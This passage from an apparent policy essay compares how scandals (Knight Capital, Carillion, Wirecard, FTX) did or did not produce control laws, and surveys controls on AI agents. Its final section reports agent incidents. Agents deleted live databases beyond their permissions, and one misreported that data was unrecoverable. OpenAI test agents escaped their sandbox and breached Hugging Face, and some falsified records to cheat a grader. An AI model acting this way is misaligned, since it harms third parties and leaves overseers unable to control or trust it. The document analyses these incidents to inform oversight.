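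The Knight Capital case counts against the view that self-interest produces good controls. Knight bore most of the loss itself, had a legal duty to prevent it and had been through a smaller version less than a year earlier. The case counts nearly as much against the view that the main thing is to pass a rule in time. The relevant rule had been in force for more than a year before the failure, and it specified the type of control that would have limited the damage. But it required controls to be "reasonably designed", and the firm itself was the first to judge what was reasonable.

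One failure does not show that the rule was useless. If a broker's filter stops a runaway program after three seconds, the public is unlikely to hear about it, and nobody can count the disasters that the rule prevented. Knight shows only that serious failures can still happen after a rule is adopted if a firm's controls don't work.

Knight's router followed a fixed procedure and could not choose a new one, so in that respect it is a poor model for an AI agent. But nobody had checked a change to the live system, a limit was not connected to anything that could enforce it, and the router worked much faster than the people watching it. The coding agents that deleted live databases in 2025 and 2026 exposed similar gaps.

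### Regulation SCI, 2014

The SEC's next big rule on market technology was Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), proposed in March 2013 and adopted in November 2014. It applies to exchanges, clearing agencies (which settle trades), the largest alternative trading platforms and the services that distribute share prices. They must keep written procedures for the capacity, security and resilience of their systems, correct faults, tell the SEC promptly about serious ones and review the systems every year.

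Much of this was already familiar to exchanges, because the SEC had been asking them to follow a similar voluntary programme since 1989. Several failures then made the voluntary programme look weak. Technical faults disrupted Facebook's first day of trading on Nasdaq in May 2012, Knight's error followed in August, and a breakdown at Nasdaq in August 2013 halted trading in its listed shares for about three hours.

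Regulation SCI left out most brokers, however, and it does not cover an order router like Knight's. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

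## FTX, Carillion and Wirecard: when scandal does and does not change the law

Historians of financial scandals can easily end up studying mainly the ones that changed the rules. Toms (2019) compiled a database of 221 British corporate scandals between 1800 and 2009 in *Financial scandals*. He chose five British and American cases for close study, including McKesson, because earlier writers already treated them as turning points.

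The collapses of Carillion, Wirecard and FTX were all large and involved very poor controls, but lawmakers responded to them very differently. After Carillion failed in 2018, British governments promised a law for years and then dropped it. Germany passed one within a year of Wirecard's collapse in 2020. In the United States, FTX's collapse in 2022 had no clear effect on federal law.

### Carillion's cheerful accounts

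Carillion built roads and hospitals for the British government and provided school meals. In March 2017 it published healthy-looking accounts, then paid a record dividend of £79 million. In July it cut the value of its contracts by £845 million, and by September the total cut had reached £1,045 million, as much as its profits for the previous seven years combined. It went into liquidation in January 2018 with liabilities of nearly £7 billion and £29 million in cash.

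According to the House of Commons' *Carillion* (2018), a joint report by two committees of MPs, the 27,000 members of Carillion's pension schemes faced reduced pensions, its suppliers and other short-term creditors stood to lose most of the roughly £2 billion they were owed, and the government committed £150 million to keep essential services running.

The MPs concluded that Carillion had systematically manipulated its accounts "in defiance of internal controls". KPMG collected £29 million over 19 years as the company's auditor and never qualified its audit opinion. Deloitte, which Carillion paid more than £10 million as internal auditor, had not made the company's controls work. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, had spotted problems in Carillion's accounts in 2015 and failed to follow them up. The MPs also complained that the government had responded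 to earlier corporate failures with "seemingly endless consultation".

### Eight years of consultation

The government commissioned three independent reviews, which its chronology, *Audit and corporate governance reform*, links to Carillion's collapse. Sir John Kingman examined the FRC and recommended replacing it with a regulator created by statute. The Competition and Markets Authority studied the audit market, in which four firms audited almost all of the largest companies. Sir Donald Brydon looked at what an audit should cover. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*, he recommended a British version of the Sarbanes-Oxley report on controls, with outside attestation.

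In March 2021, more than three years after the collapse, the government published a white paper that took up much of this. It proposed an Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority with power to punish directors as well as auditors. The government also consulted on how much outside checking a directors' statement on internal controls should have. Travers Smith's *Audit and corporate governance shake-up* reports that respondents opposed compulsory assurance on the American model, so in May 2022 the government decided to ask the FRC to put a directors' statement into the UK Corporate Governance Code without requiring assurance. A similar dispute over the auditor's opinion had helped to sink the SEC's proposal in 1980.

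The rest of the audit reforms were cut back as well. In July 2023 ministers put draft regulations before Parliament that would have made very large companies explain how they would stay in business, among other disclosures. Ministers withdrew them three months later, citing the cost to companies. The King's Speech that November, which set out the government's bills for the coming session, left out audit reform.

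Kevin Hollinrake, the minister responsible, had once campaigned for the reforms. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Delivering audit reform* (2024), he told MPs in March 2024 that he still supported them but that Parliament had no time for them, and that "you legislate as a last resort". He pointed out that the FRC had new leaders and now rated about 80 percent of the audits it reviewed as good, up from 70 percent five years earlier.

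The FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, agreed that audits had improved but told the same hearing that his powers had serious gaps. He said the FRC relied on firms to hand over information voluntarily, which slowed investigations, and on voluntary payments for 40 percent of its income. It could not hold directors to the standards that applied to accountants, and some large private companies fell outside its remit.

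The Labour opposition had by then promised to pass the bill. Once in government, Labour included a draft in its first King's Speech, in July 2024, but a year later ministers postponed it because they had too much other legislation. In January 2026 they dropped it. McDougall (2026), the minister who wrote to tell the committee, said the government wanted growth and lighter burdens on business, parliamentary time was short, and the need for major reform was "less pressing than it was". In September the government opened a consultation on simplifying company reporting.

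McDougall had a point about audit quality. Even the accountants' institute ICAEW, which was disappointed by the decision, considers audits vastly better than in 2018, according to its *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026). Yet much of the improvement happened while firms expected a stronger regulator, and some of it, such as separating audit from consulting, was voluntary. That improvement then became an argument against passing the law. Nobody can yet tell how much of it will last without the threat of legislation.

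British ministers did roughly what Romano had wanted from Congress in 2002. They commissioned experts, consulted, published a plan and consulted again. That took four years, which included a pandemic and a change of prime minister, and another three prime ministers had taken office by the time the bill died. Careful preparation gives opponents time and lets the public forget, though it does not have to end in failure.

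### The declaration that survived

The FRC consulted on 18 changes to its Code and kept only a few. The most important was a new version of Provision 29, which applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. Boards already had to review their controls every year and report on the review. Now they must also declare whether their material controls were effective on the balance sheet date. If any were not, the board must describe them and say what it is doing about them.

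This calls for a conclusion that many boards had avoided. Of the 100 companies in a 2023 sample reported in the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code overview*, 84 said they had carried out a review, 69 reported on whether the controls were effective, and only 27 covered all their material controls.

The provision is broader than Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley because it covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial reporting. It is also much weaker, because a company may depart from the Code if it explains why, and no outside auditor has to test the controls. The auditor reads the declaration and considers whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts or with what the audit found, which is close to what the SEC proposed in 1988. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) adds that the board's declaration can be correct even if the auditor finds a significant deficiency in the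 same area as a material control. A board like Carillion's, whose outside directors did not challenge the executives, would probably have declared its controls effective.

Companies seem to be taking the provision seriously. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), published in November, found that 92 of 100 companies reported preparing for it and that 68 companies were considering AI within their risk frameworks. If a company lets AI agents release payments, the limits on those agents could well count as material controls, and the board would have to vouch for them even though Parliament had passed no law on agents.

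Carillion therefore meets the test for a defining scandal, since the white paper named it as a reason for reform and led to the new provision. But eight years later it had produced a professional standard with an opt-out and no audit law.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, was in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It claimed to earn much of its profit in Asia through partner firms and to keep the money in accounts run by a trustee. On 18 June 2020 it announced that its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion of this cash. The two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money said Wirecard was not their client and the account documents were forged. The company filed for insolvency on 25 June.

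The Wirecard fraud resembled McKesson's. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY relied on documents from the trustee and the company, without directly asking a bank in Singapore about cash that Wirecard said it held there. Equity Funding's auditors had made much the same mistake.

The German parliament passed the Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity on 20 May 2021, less than eleven months after Wirecard's insolvency, and it took effect on 1 July. Wirecard clearly fits the definition, since the law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Consequences of Wirecard Scandal* (2021), describes the act as a reaction to the collapse, and the government's explanation of the bill also cited the need to restore confidence in the German market.

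Under Germany's FISG, listed companies must set up "appropriate and effective" internal control and risk management systems, as Pohlmann & Company's *FISG's objective is to prevent Wirecard 2.0* (2021) explains. They must also have an audit committee, which was previously optional for most of them, with at least two financial experts. The Act gave BaFin, the federal financial regulator, direct power to investigate company accounts. Until then, a small private panel had made the first inquiries. It had begun to examine Wirecard in early 2019 and had not finished when the company collapsed.

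Like the British, German lawmakers did not require an outside auditor to test the new control systems. They also made the management board responsible for those systems. Prosecutors charged Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, with fraud, which he denied. A dishonest board can build a control system that looks appropriate and then ignore it, so the stronger audit committee and regulator probably matter more for fraud by the board.

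### Why Germany acted and Britain did not

Carillion did more obvious harm to ordinary people than Wirecard. It cost pensioners part of their income and taxpayers at least £150 million, whereas Wirecard's losses fell mostly on shareholders and lenders. The United States passed a control law for banks in 1991 after the government had paid for bank failures, but public losses did not lead to a similar law in Britain.

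Regulators had also failed in both countries, but the German failure was far more embarrassing. The Financial Times, a foreign newspaper, had published allegations about Wirecard for years, and it was right. In February 2019 BaFin responded by banning investors from betting against the company's shares for two months, and then filed a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists. In Britain, the FRC had merely been timid, and ministers could replace its leaders without a new law.

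BaFin also answered to the finance ministry. The finance minister, Olaf Scholz, was the Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor in the election of September 2021, and a parliamentary inquiry questioned him in public that April. He had good reason to want a law in place before the vote. German bills also lapse if the Bundestag has not passed them by the end of its term. The opposition did not oppose reform as such. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses* (2021) lists a motion from the Free Democrats with their own guidelines for reform after Wirecard.

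In Britain the minister responsible for audit reform was usually not the one in office when Carillion failed, and none of them expected to lose an election over it. I give this more weight than the differences between the two frauds, but that is a judgment, because I am comparing only two countries and they differ in at least four ways.

### FTX and approval by emoji

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run from the Bahamas, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, about $8 billion short of what it owed customers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend customers' deposits.

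John Ray, who took over as FTX's chief executive and had earlier managed Enron after its collapse, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts. Employees requested payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with personalised emojis. Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that deleted messages automatically and encouraged staff to do the same, so there was little record of who had decided what. Staff used an unsecured group email account to access the keys to the company's digital assets.

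One control at FTX did work for everybody except Alameda. If a customer's trades lost too much, the software automatically sold the customer's holdings before the account fell below zero. Ray found that FTX had secretly exempted Alameda. At Bankman-Fried's trial, his co-founder Gary Wang testified that he had changed the code on Bankman-Fried's instructions to let Alameda's balance go negative. An auditor who tested the software on an ordinary account would have found nothing wrong.

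### A scandal with two explanations

Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, political scientists who argue that scandals change policy when the public comes to share one interpretation of them, surveyed Americans shortly after FTX collapsed. According to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of their book, 31 percent of Democrats but only 14 percent of Republicans agreed that a lack of regulation had caused the collapse. Republicans tended to blame one crook, a prominent donor to the Democrats, while Democrats tended to blame the system that had let him operate. The figure was 42 percent among Democrats who first heard the news from a left-leaning outlet and 12 percent among Republicans who heard it from a right-wing one. People choose their news sources, though, so the outlets may not have caused the wider gap.

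Even among Democrats, fewer than a third blamed weak regulation, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation. A CNBC survey from late November, which NECN reported, found that a majority favoured strong regulation of cryptocurrency. An Economist/YouGov poll the next month found that members of both parties were more likely to support additional regulation than to oppose it, but that 48 percent of Americans had no opinion of Bankman-Fried, even as he was on his way back from the Bahamas to face trial. Voters of both parties would apparently have accepted new rules but did not care enough to punish anyone for failing to pass them. The division was sharper in Congress, where Republicans kept opposing rules they thought would curb innovation, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will Crypto Regulation Become a Partisan Issue?*.

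The partisan dispute over new rules also had substance. Stealing customers' money was already a crime, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried within a year. FTX's main exchange was also outside the United States, where a federal rule would have had limited reach. But FTX also owned LedgerX, a small American derivatives business supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. LedgerX had to keep customers' assets separate, and it stayed solvent when almost everything around it collapsed. It is only one company, but it is the best evidence that ordinary regulation would have helped.

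When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Senate already had a bill, introduced that August, that would have let the commission supervise crypto trading and required platforms to protect customers' funds. But Bankman-Fried had lobbied for it, and after the collapse few senators wanted to be seen passing it. The European Union was further along. Its negotiators had agreed on a crypto law in June 2022, and the European Parliament approved it in April 2023.

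### The crypto law that did pass

The first major federal law on cryptocurrency was the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It covers stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens and publish their holdings monthly. An accounting firm examines the monthly report, and the issuer's chief executive and finance chief certify it, much as executives of listed companies certify accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley.

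FTX was an exchange, so hardly any of this would have applied to it. The White House promoted the Act as a way to protect consumers, make the United States a leader in digital assets and increase demand for government debt. FTX was at most a background influence on the Act, and it does not pass the test for a defining scandal here.

The House passed a broader bill in the same week, the CLARITY Act, which would require exchanges to keep customers' assets apart from their own. The Senate was still arguing over its version in early 2026. Supporters can fairly cite FTX as a reason to separate the assets, but the crypto industry had also become one of the strongest advocates of federal legislation. It had spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections and wanted clear rules in place of the SEC's lawsuits. The scandal made regulation popular for a while, but Congress did not start passing crypto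 laws until the companies wanted them too.

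## Controls on AI agents before July 2026

Many people had worked on agent controls before AI companies began to disclose breakouts in July 2026. But nearly all of the detailed work was optional to adopt, and the new AI laws dealt mainly with companies that build models, not the much larger number that use agents.

### What firms did by choice

Some large firms were well advanced in their controls on agents. JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, that it was adapting its governance to agents. The practices it listed include giving each agent an identity and only the access it needs, referring riskier actions to a person, circuit breakers, and a way for staff to override the agent. The bank said it had "identified" these practices, so they may not have been in place for every agent.

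Surveys suggest that most firms had done much less. In the broadest, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. This survey is the source of the 21 percent figure for mature governance of agents. It also found that 74 percent expected to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027. Deloitte sells advice on governance and respondents judged their own maturity, so the 21 percent figure is a poor guide to how many firms had any particular control.

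Software vendors ran or sponsored most of the narrower surveys on particular controls. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, surveyed 459 organisations and found that 26 percent restricted agents to authorised tasks and data (*AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys*). Saviynt, which sells identity software, co-sponsored a survey of 235 senior security managers at large companies (Çıtak, 2026). AI tools had access to core business systems in 71 percent of their organisations, but only 16 percent governed that access effectively.

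Cequence Security, another vendor, helped survey 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Lagonsin (2026), in *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*, reports that 94 percent were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent enforced that limit. So at least 61 percent were confident without enforcing it. The results came out in September, after the breakouts, but I doubt firms had more limits in June.

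Organisations logged their agents' actions more often than they limited them, but the logs were often weak. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) is a Cloud Security Alliance survey report hosted by Aembit, which sells access software. According to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents*, 43 percent of organisations used shared service accounts for their agents, and 31 percent let agents act under a person's login. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives the share relying only on logs and monitoring after the event as 39 percent. Logs can't stop a bad payment, and shared logins make them poorer records. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8 percent of respondents said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions.

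Few firms seem prepared to stop an agent quickly. Kiteworks found that 21 percent could automatically cut off a misbehaving agent. Stephen T, an individual who wrote to the FSB, cites a survey of 230 American banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. About 34 percent named the procedure for shutting down a model as the AI risk for which their bank was least prepared.

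ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, reportedly found that 56 percent of the people it polled could not say how quickly they could halt an AI system. Intelligibberish's blog post *56% of Security Pros Can't Kill Their AI Systems* (2026) claims that they can't stop their systems at all, which doesn't follow. But one in five also didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, and a firm in that position would probably be slow to shut the system down.

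Vendors gain from making the problem look large, and they choose the survey questions. Monte Carlo, which sponsored the survey in which 64 percent had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared, also sells monitoring software. If the vendors' figures understate the adoption of controls by half, about 42 percent of organisations would be able to cut off a misbehaving agent automatically, and 52 percent would confine agents to authorised tasks. But managers tend to overrate their own controls, as Cequence's respondents apparently did, which creates some bias in the other direction.

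When Congress made audits compulsory in 1933, voluntary auditing was already more common than controls on AI agents were in 2026. The populations differ, but firms in 2026 look more like the public companies of 1900, when fewer than 30 percent had an auditor, than those of 1933. The firms in 2026 had been using agents for only a year or two.

### Guidance that nobody had to follow

Singapore published the first government framework specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes it as a guide for any organisation that deploys agents. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting the risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. It advises companies to restrict an agent's access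 to tools and data and to decide in advance where a person must approve its actions. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

The United States was at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, launched a programme on agent standards on 17 February. The main reason given in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* is commercial: businesses will hesitate to use agents that they can't trust or connect to other systems. The programme covers industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. It is meant to produce "voluntary guidelines", according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). By early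 April, the agency had mostly asked for comments.

NIST also had an older project to adapt its catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must use, to AI. A concept paper in August 2025 proposed separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 NIST released an outline of a version for AI that makes predictions. The two versions for agents were still only proposals in October, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The title changed that month because an executive order had told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". If NIST finishes the agent versions, they could matter more than most guidance, since agencies already have to use the underlying catalogue.

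COSO published its guidance on generative AI six days after NIST's announcement. In it, Emett and four co-authors (2026) divide generative AI into eight uses, one of which is agents that carry out tasks in several steps. For these agents, they recommend a named steward for each workflow, tests of any change to how the agent routes work, and approval of such changes by more than one person. They also say that people who can alter an AI system's settings should not approve its output, and they recommend keeping logs of prompts, outputs and model versions for the most important processes.

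The paper's example of an agent going wrong is mild. The agent sends an auditor's working papers to a junior employee because of a faulty label. The paper also warns that agents can have too much authority, but it is mostly about mistakes inside a company's own processes. It discusses undoing a bad change to the settings much more than stopping an agent partway through a task.

KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) explains that COSO's guidance on generative AI does not update its 2013 framework or set requirements. But if managers rely on an AI system's output as evidence that a financial control works, the guidance calls for the same quality of evidence as for any other control. Uniqus' *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026) adds that the SEC holds management responsible for controls over any technology used in financial reporting, and that PCAOB inspectors are paying more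 attention to how auditors examine clients' AI. Uniqus sells help with these duties, but it is right that Section 404, which applies to listed companies, has no exemption for work done by software.

### The most detailed proposals, for banks

The FSB came closest to a full set of agent controls. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report of 10 June, has twelve practices for financial firms, with specific suggestions for agents:

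- Give every agent its own identifier and the minimum access it needs.
- Define which actions it may not take, and which need a person's approval.
- For payments above a set value, require a person's approval or two authorisations.
- Keep agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person has to carry out the transaction, and keep an audit trail.
- Have a "kill switch", which may shut the system down completely or hand its work back to people in stages.

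The FSB also wants firms to investigate staff who always approve an agent's recommendations, which could reveal approvals given after only a quick check.

In its announcement, the FSB (2026) said it did not intend the practices as an international standard and had not written them for the recent risks from the most advanced models. It invited comments until 22 July and planned a final version for October. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, urged it to keep the practices and the accompanying case studies from becoming prescriptive rules. But the national authorities that sit on the FSB also supervise banks, so a bank that lost money through an agent with no payment limit could expect its supervisor to question the missing limit, even though the bank had broken no rule.

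The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) raised a more technical objection. The FSB's draft suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision, but an annex accepts that the reasoning a model displays may not be how it reached its answer. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* argues that firms should keep records of what the agent did, including which tools it used, under which permissions, who approved the action and what happened next. The argument is persuasive because an agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence, as was McKesson's account of its own drug stocks, which its auditors accepted.

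AIUC publishes a set of agent controls called AIUC-1, so it would benefit commercially if more firms wanted outside assurance. To prevent an unauthorised refund, for instance, AIUC-1 calls for a list of approved tools, limits on the rate or value of transactions, and a log of each tool use. An assessor then tries to make the agent break the limits. Human approval of sensitive actions is supplementary in this example, so a firm could do without it.

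Insurers can make controls like these a condition of cover, which binds the customer by contract. They can also decline the risk. From January 2026, standard forms from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, but unlike a condition, it doesn't require specific controls.

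### Four government measures

By July 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws on advanced AI models, and President Trump had signed an executive order. The three laws define who they cover partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model or by the developer's revenue. The order left that definition to officials.

| Measure | Who is covered | What they must report | By when | Position in early July 2026 |
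|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier (most advanced) models, with revenue above $500 million | Safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
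| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers of such models; incident reporting only for those posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2 June | Developers of "covered frontier models" that choose to take part | No incidents; they may give the government early access to a model | Up to 30 days before release | Officials were still defining the covered models |

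None of these controls followed a defining scandal. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He then asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that lawmakers should use evidence from simulations, testing and the history of other industries, as well as from harms that had already happened. It favoured public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, because even perfect safety policies would not prevent every serious harm.

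Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish policies for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Several were already publishing such policies voluntarily, so the main change for them was that breaking their own policies became a violation of state law. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have treated a model acting without a user's request as a reportable incident if this showed a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The state also created an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the Act.

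OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted European lawmakers to add detailed duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021 with little about them. Every provider of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure. The Act's rules on human oversight and logs are closer to agent controls, but they apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and were not due to take effect before August 2026.

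The American order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he feared the text would slow American companies down. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed the government 90 days with a new model, while the final order allows 30. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It gave officials 60 days to settle which models it covers, a decision assigned to the director of the National Security Agency.

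According to EY, some opponents feared that the voluntary review would become compulsory. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled". Trump had repealed many of President Biden's AI rules on returning to office. In the same week, a Democrat and a Republican in the House released a draft bill that would have required developers of frontier models to undergo outside audits and report incidents. It would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years. EY thought Congress was unlikely to pass any sweeping AI law in 2026.

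### How much of this was about agents?

The laws cover some risks from agents. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also assess the risks of using their own models internally, which is where a breakout would start. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Most agent failures are far smaller, and regulators later had to consider whether the breakouts met the reporting definitions.

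The larger gap is in who has to act. Suppose the factory that ordered forty pumps rents a model from a big AI company and builds an agent on it to pay invoices. None of the four measures would require the factory to limit the agent's payments, keep a log or be able to switch the agent off. Nor would they require the factory to report it if the agent paid a forger $14 million in a day.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) make a similar criticism of the RAISE Act. They argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, and that the law should look at how independently it acts, where it is used and which tools it has. They add that when anyone can download a model, its developer can't see what it does on other people's computers, so requiring developers to report incidents will miss many of them. In June 2026, researchers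 at the University of Toronto showed that downloadable models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

Thresholds based on computing power let a company tell in advance whether the law applies to it. "Autonomy" is harder to measure, and a rule for everyone who uses an agent would reach millions of small businesses. Bommasani and colleagues defended thresholds as imperfect but necessary, provided that lawmakers keep revising them.

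The strongest binding rules on what an agent does long predated AI agents and were not about AI. Since 1977, listed companies in the United States have had to ensure that transactions happen only with management's authorisation, whether a clerk or an agent sends the money. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed their limits, whatever produced the order. These rules protect investors and markets but do little for people whose computers an agent enters during a breakout. The main federal law against hacking punishes intentional access, so it is hard to apply when no person meant the agent to break in.

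## The AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

The first widely reported accidents with AI agents harmed the companies that had chosen to use them and those companies' customers. In July 2026 AI developers began to disclose that agents they were training or testing had broken into the computers of organisations that had never agreed to take part.

### Deleted databases and Amazon's outages

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies, then wrongly told him the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin got the data back. He had been posting about the project, so the public learned of the deletion almost at once.

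The user's instruction was only text in the agent's prompt, and nothing in the software enforced it the way a payment system enforces a spending limit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. He also promised a mode that would let the agent plan but not change anything.

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system. According to the founder, Jer Crane, it hit a login problem, found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to delete the storage that held both the live data and the recent backups. The key was meant for managing web addresses but gave access to everything. Car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane published his account within days. The hosting company,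 Railway, recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions take effect only after a delay.

PocketOS lacked the kind of access limit that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act requires of listed companies, so any person or program that found the key could delete the data.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's AI agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services the previous December by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon called this user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than expected. But access controls should prevent excessive permissions, so by Amazon's own account a control was missing. Amazon then made peer review compulsory for access to live systems. After outages on its shopping site in March, the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a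 senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that AI tools had played a part in only one of the recent incidents.

Replit, Railway and Amazon all tightened their controls quickly without any law requiring it. That is decent evidence that self-interest leads companies to add controls when they or their paying customers suffer the loss. But each fix was a familiar precaution that the company adopted only after the accident.

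### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been measuring how well the models could break into software with a test called ExploitGym, and had turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping with serious hacking. The day before that disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

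According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. But from May, agents in training found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet through a shared internal service. In July, agents that were stuck on ExploitGym tasks did the same, then looked for help on other companies' systems. They got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several parts of its network by the next day.

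The agents took some private data and login details, and copied private test material from Hugging Face into a public dataset. They also used other people's accounts on four other services. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

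Most of those agents had a task they could not complete. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program using one particular flaw, and the test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with each other. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But after reading a published paper about the test, they expected an automatic grader to check their methods, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

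According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and that the training may have reinforced this behavior.

One exchange between the agents shows why approval must be independent. An agent about to run code on Hugging Face's systems noted in its written reasoning that its instructions did not cover those systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. The second agent had no more right to approve the attack than the first, so its approval was no more of a check than one McKesson brother signing for another. Other agents read the messages and refused to take part.

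The investigators also found that about 7 percent of the agents' transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications they spotted were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that these were meant to fool the grader, not people. This is still a problem for controls that rely on logging agents' actions, because an agent that can alter its log can falsify the evidence used to check it, as the Equity Funding staff could when they printed the loan lists for their own auditors.

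### The warnings before 11 July

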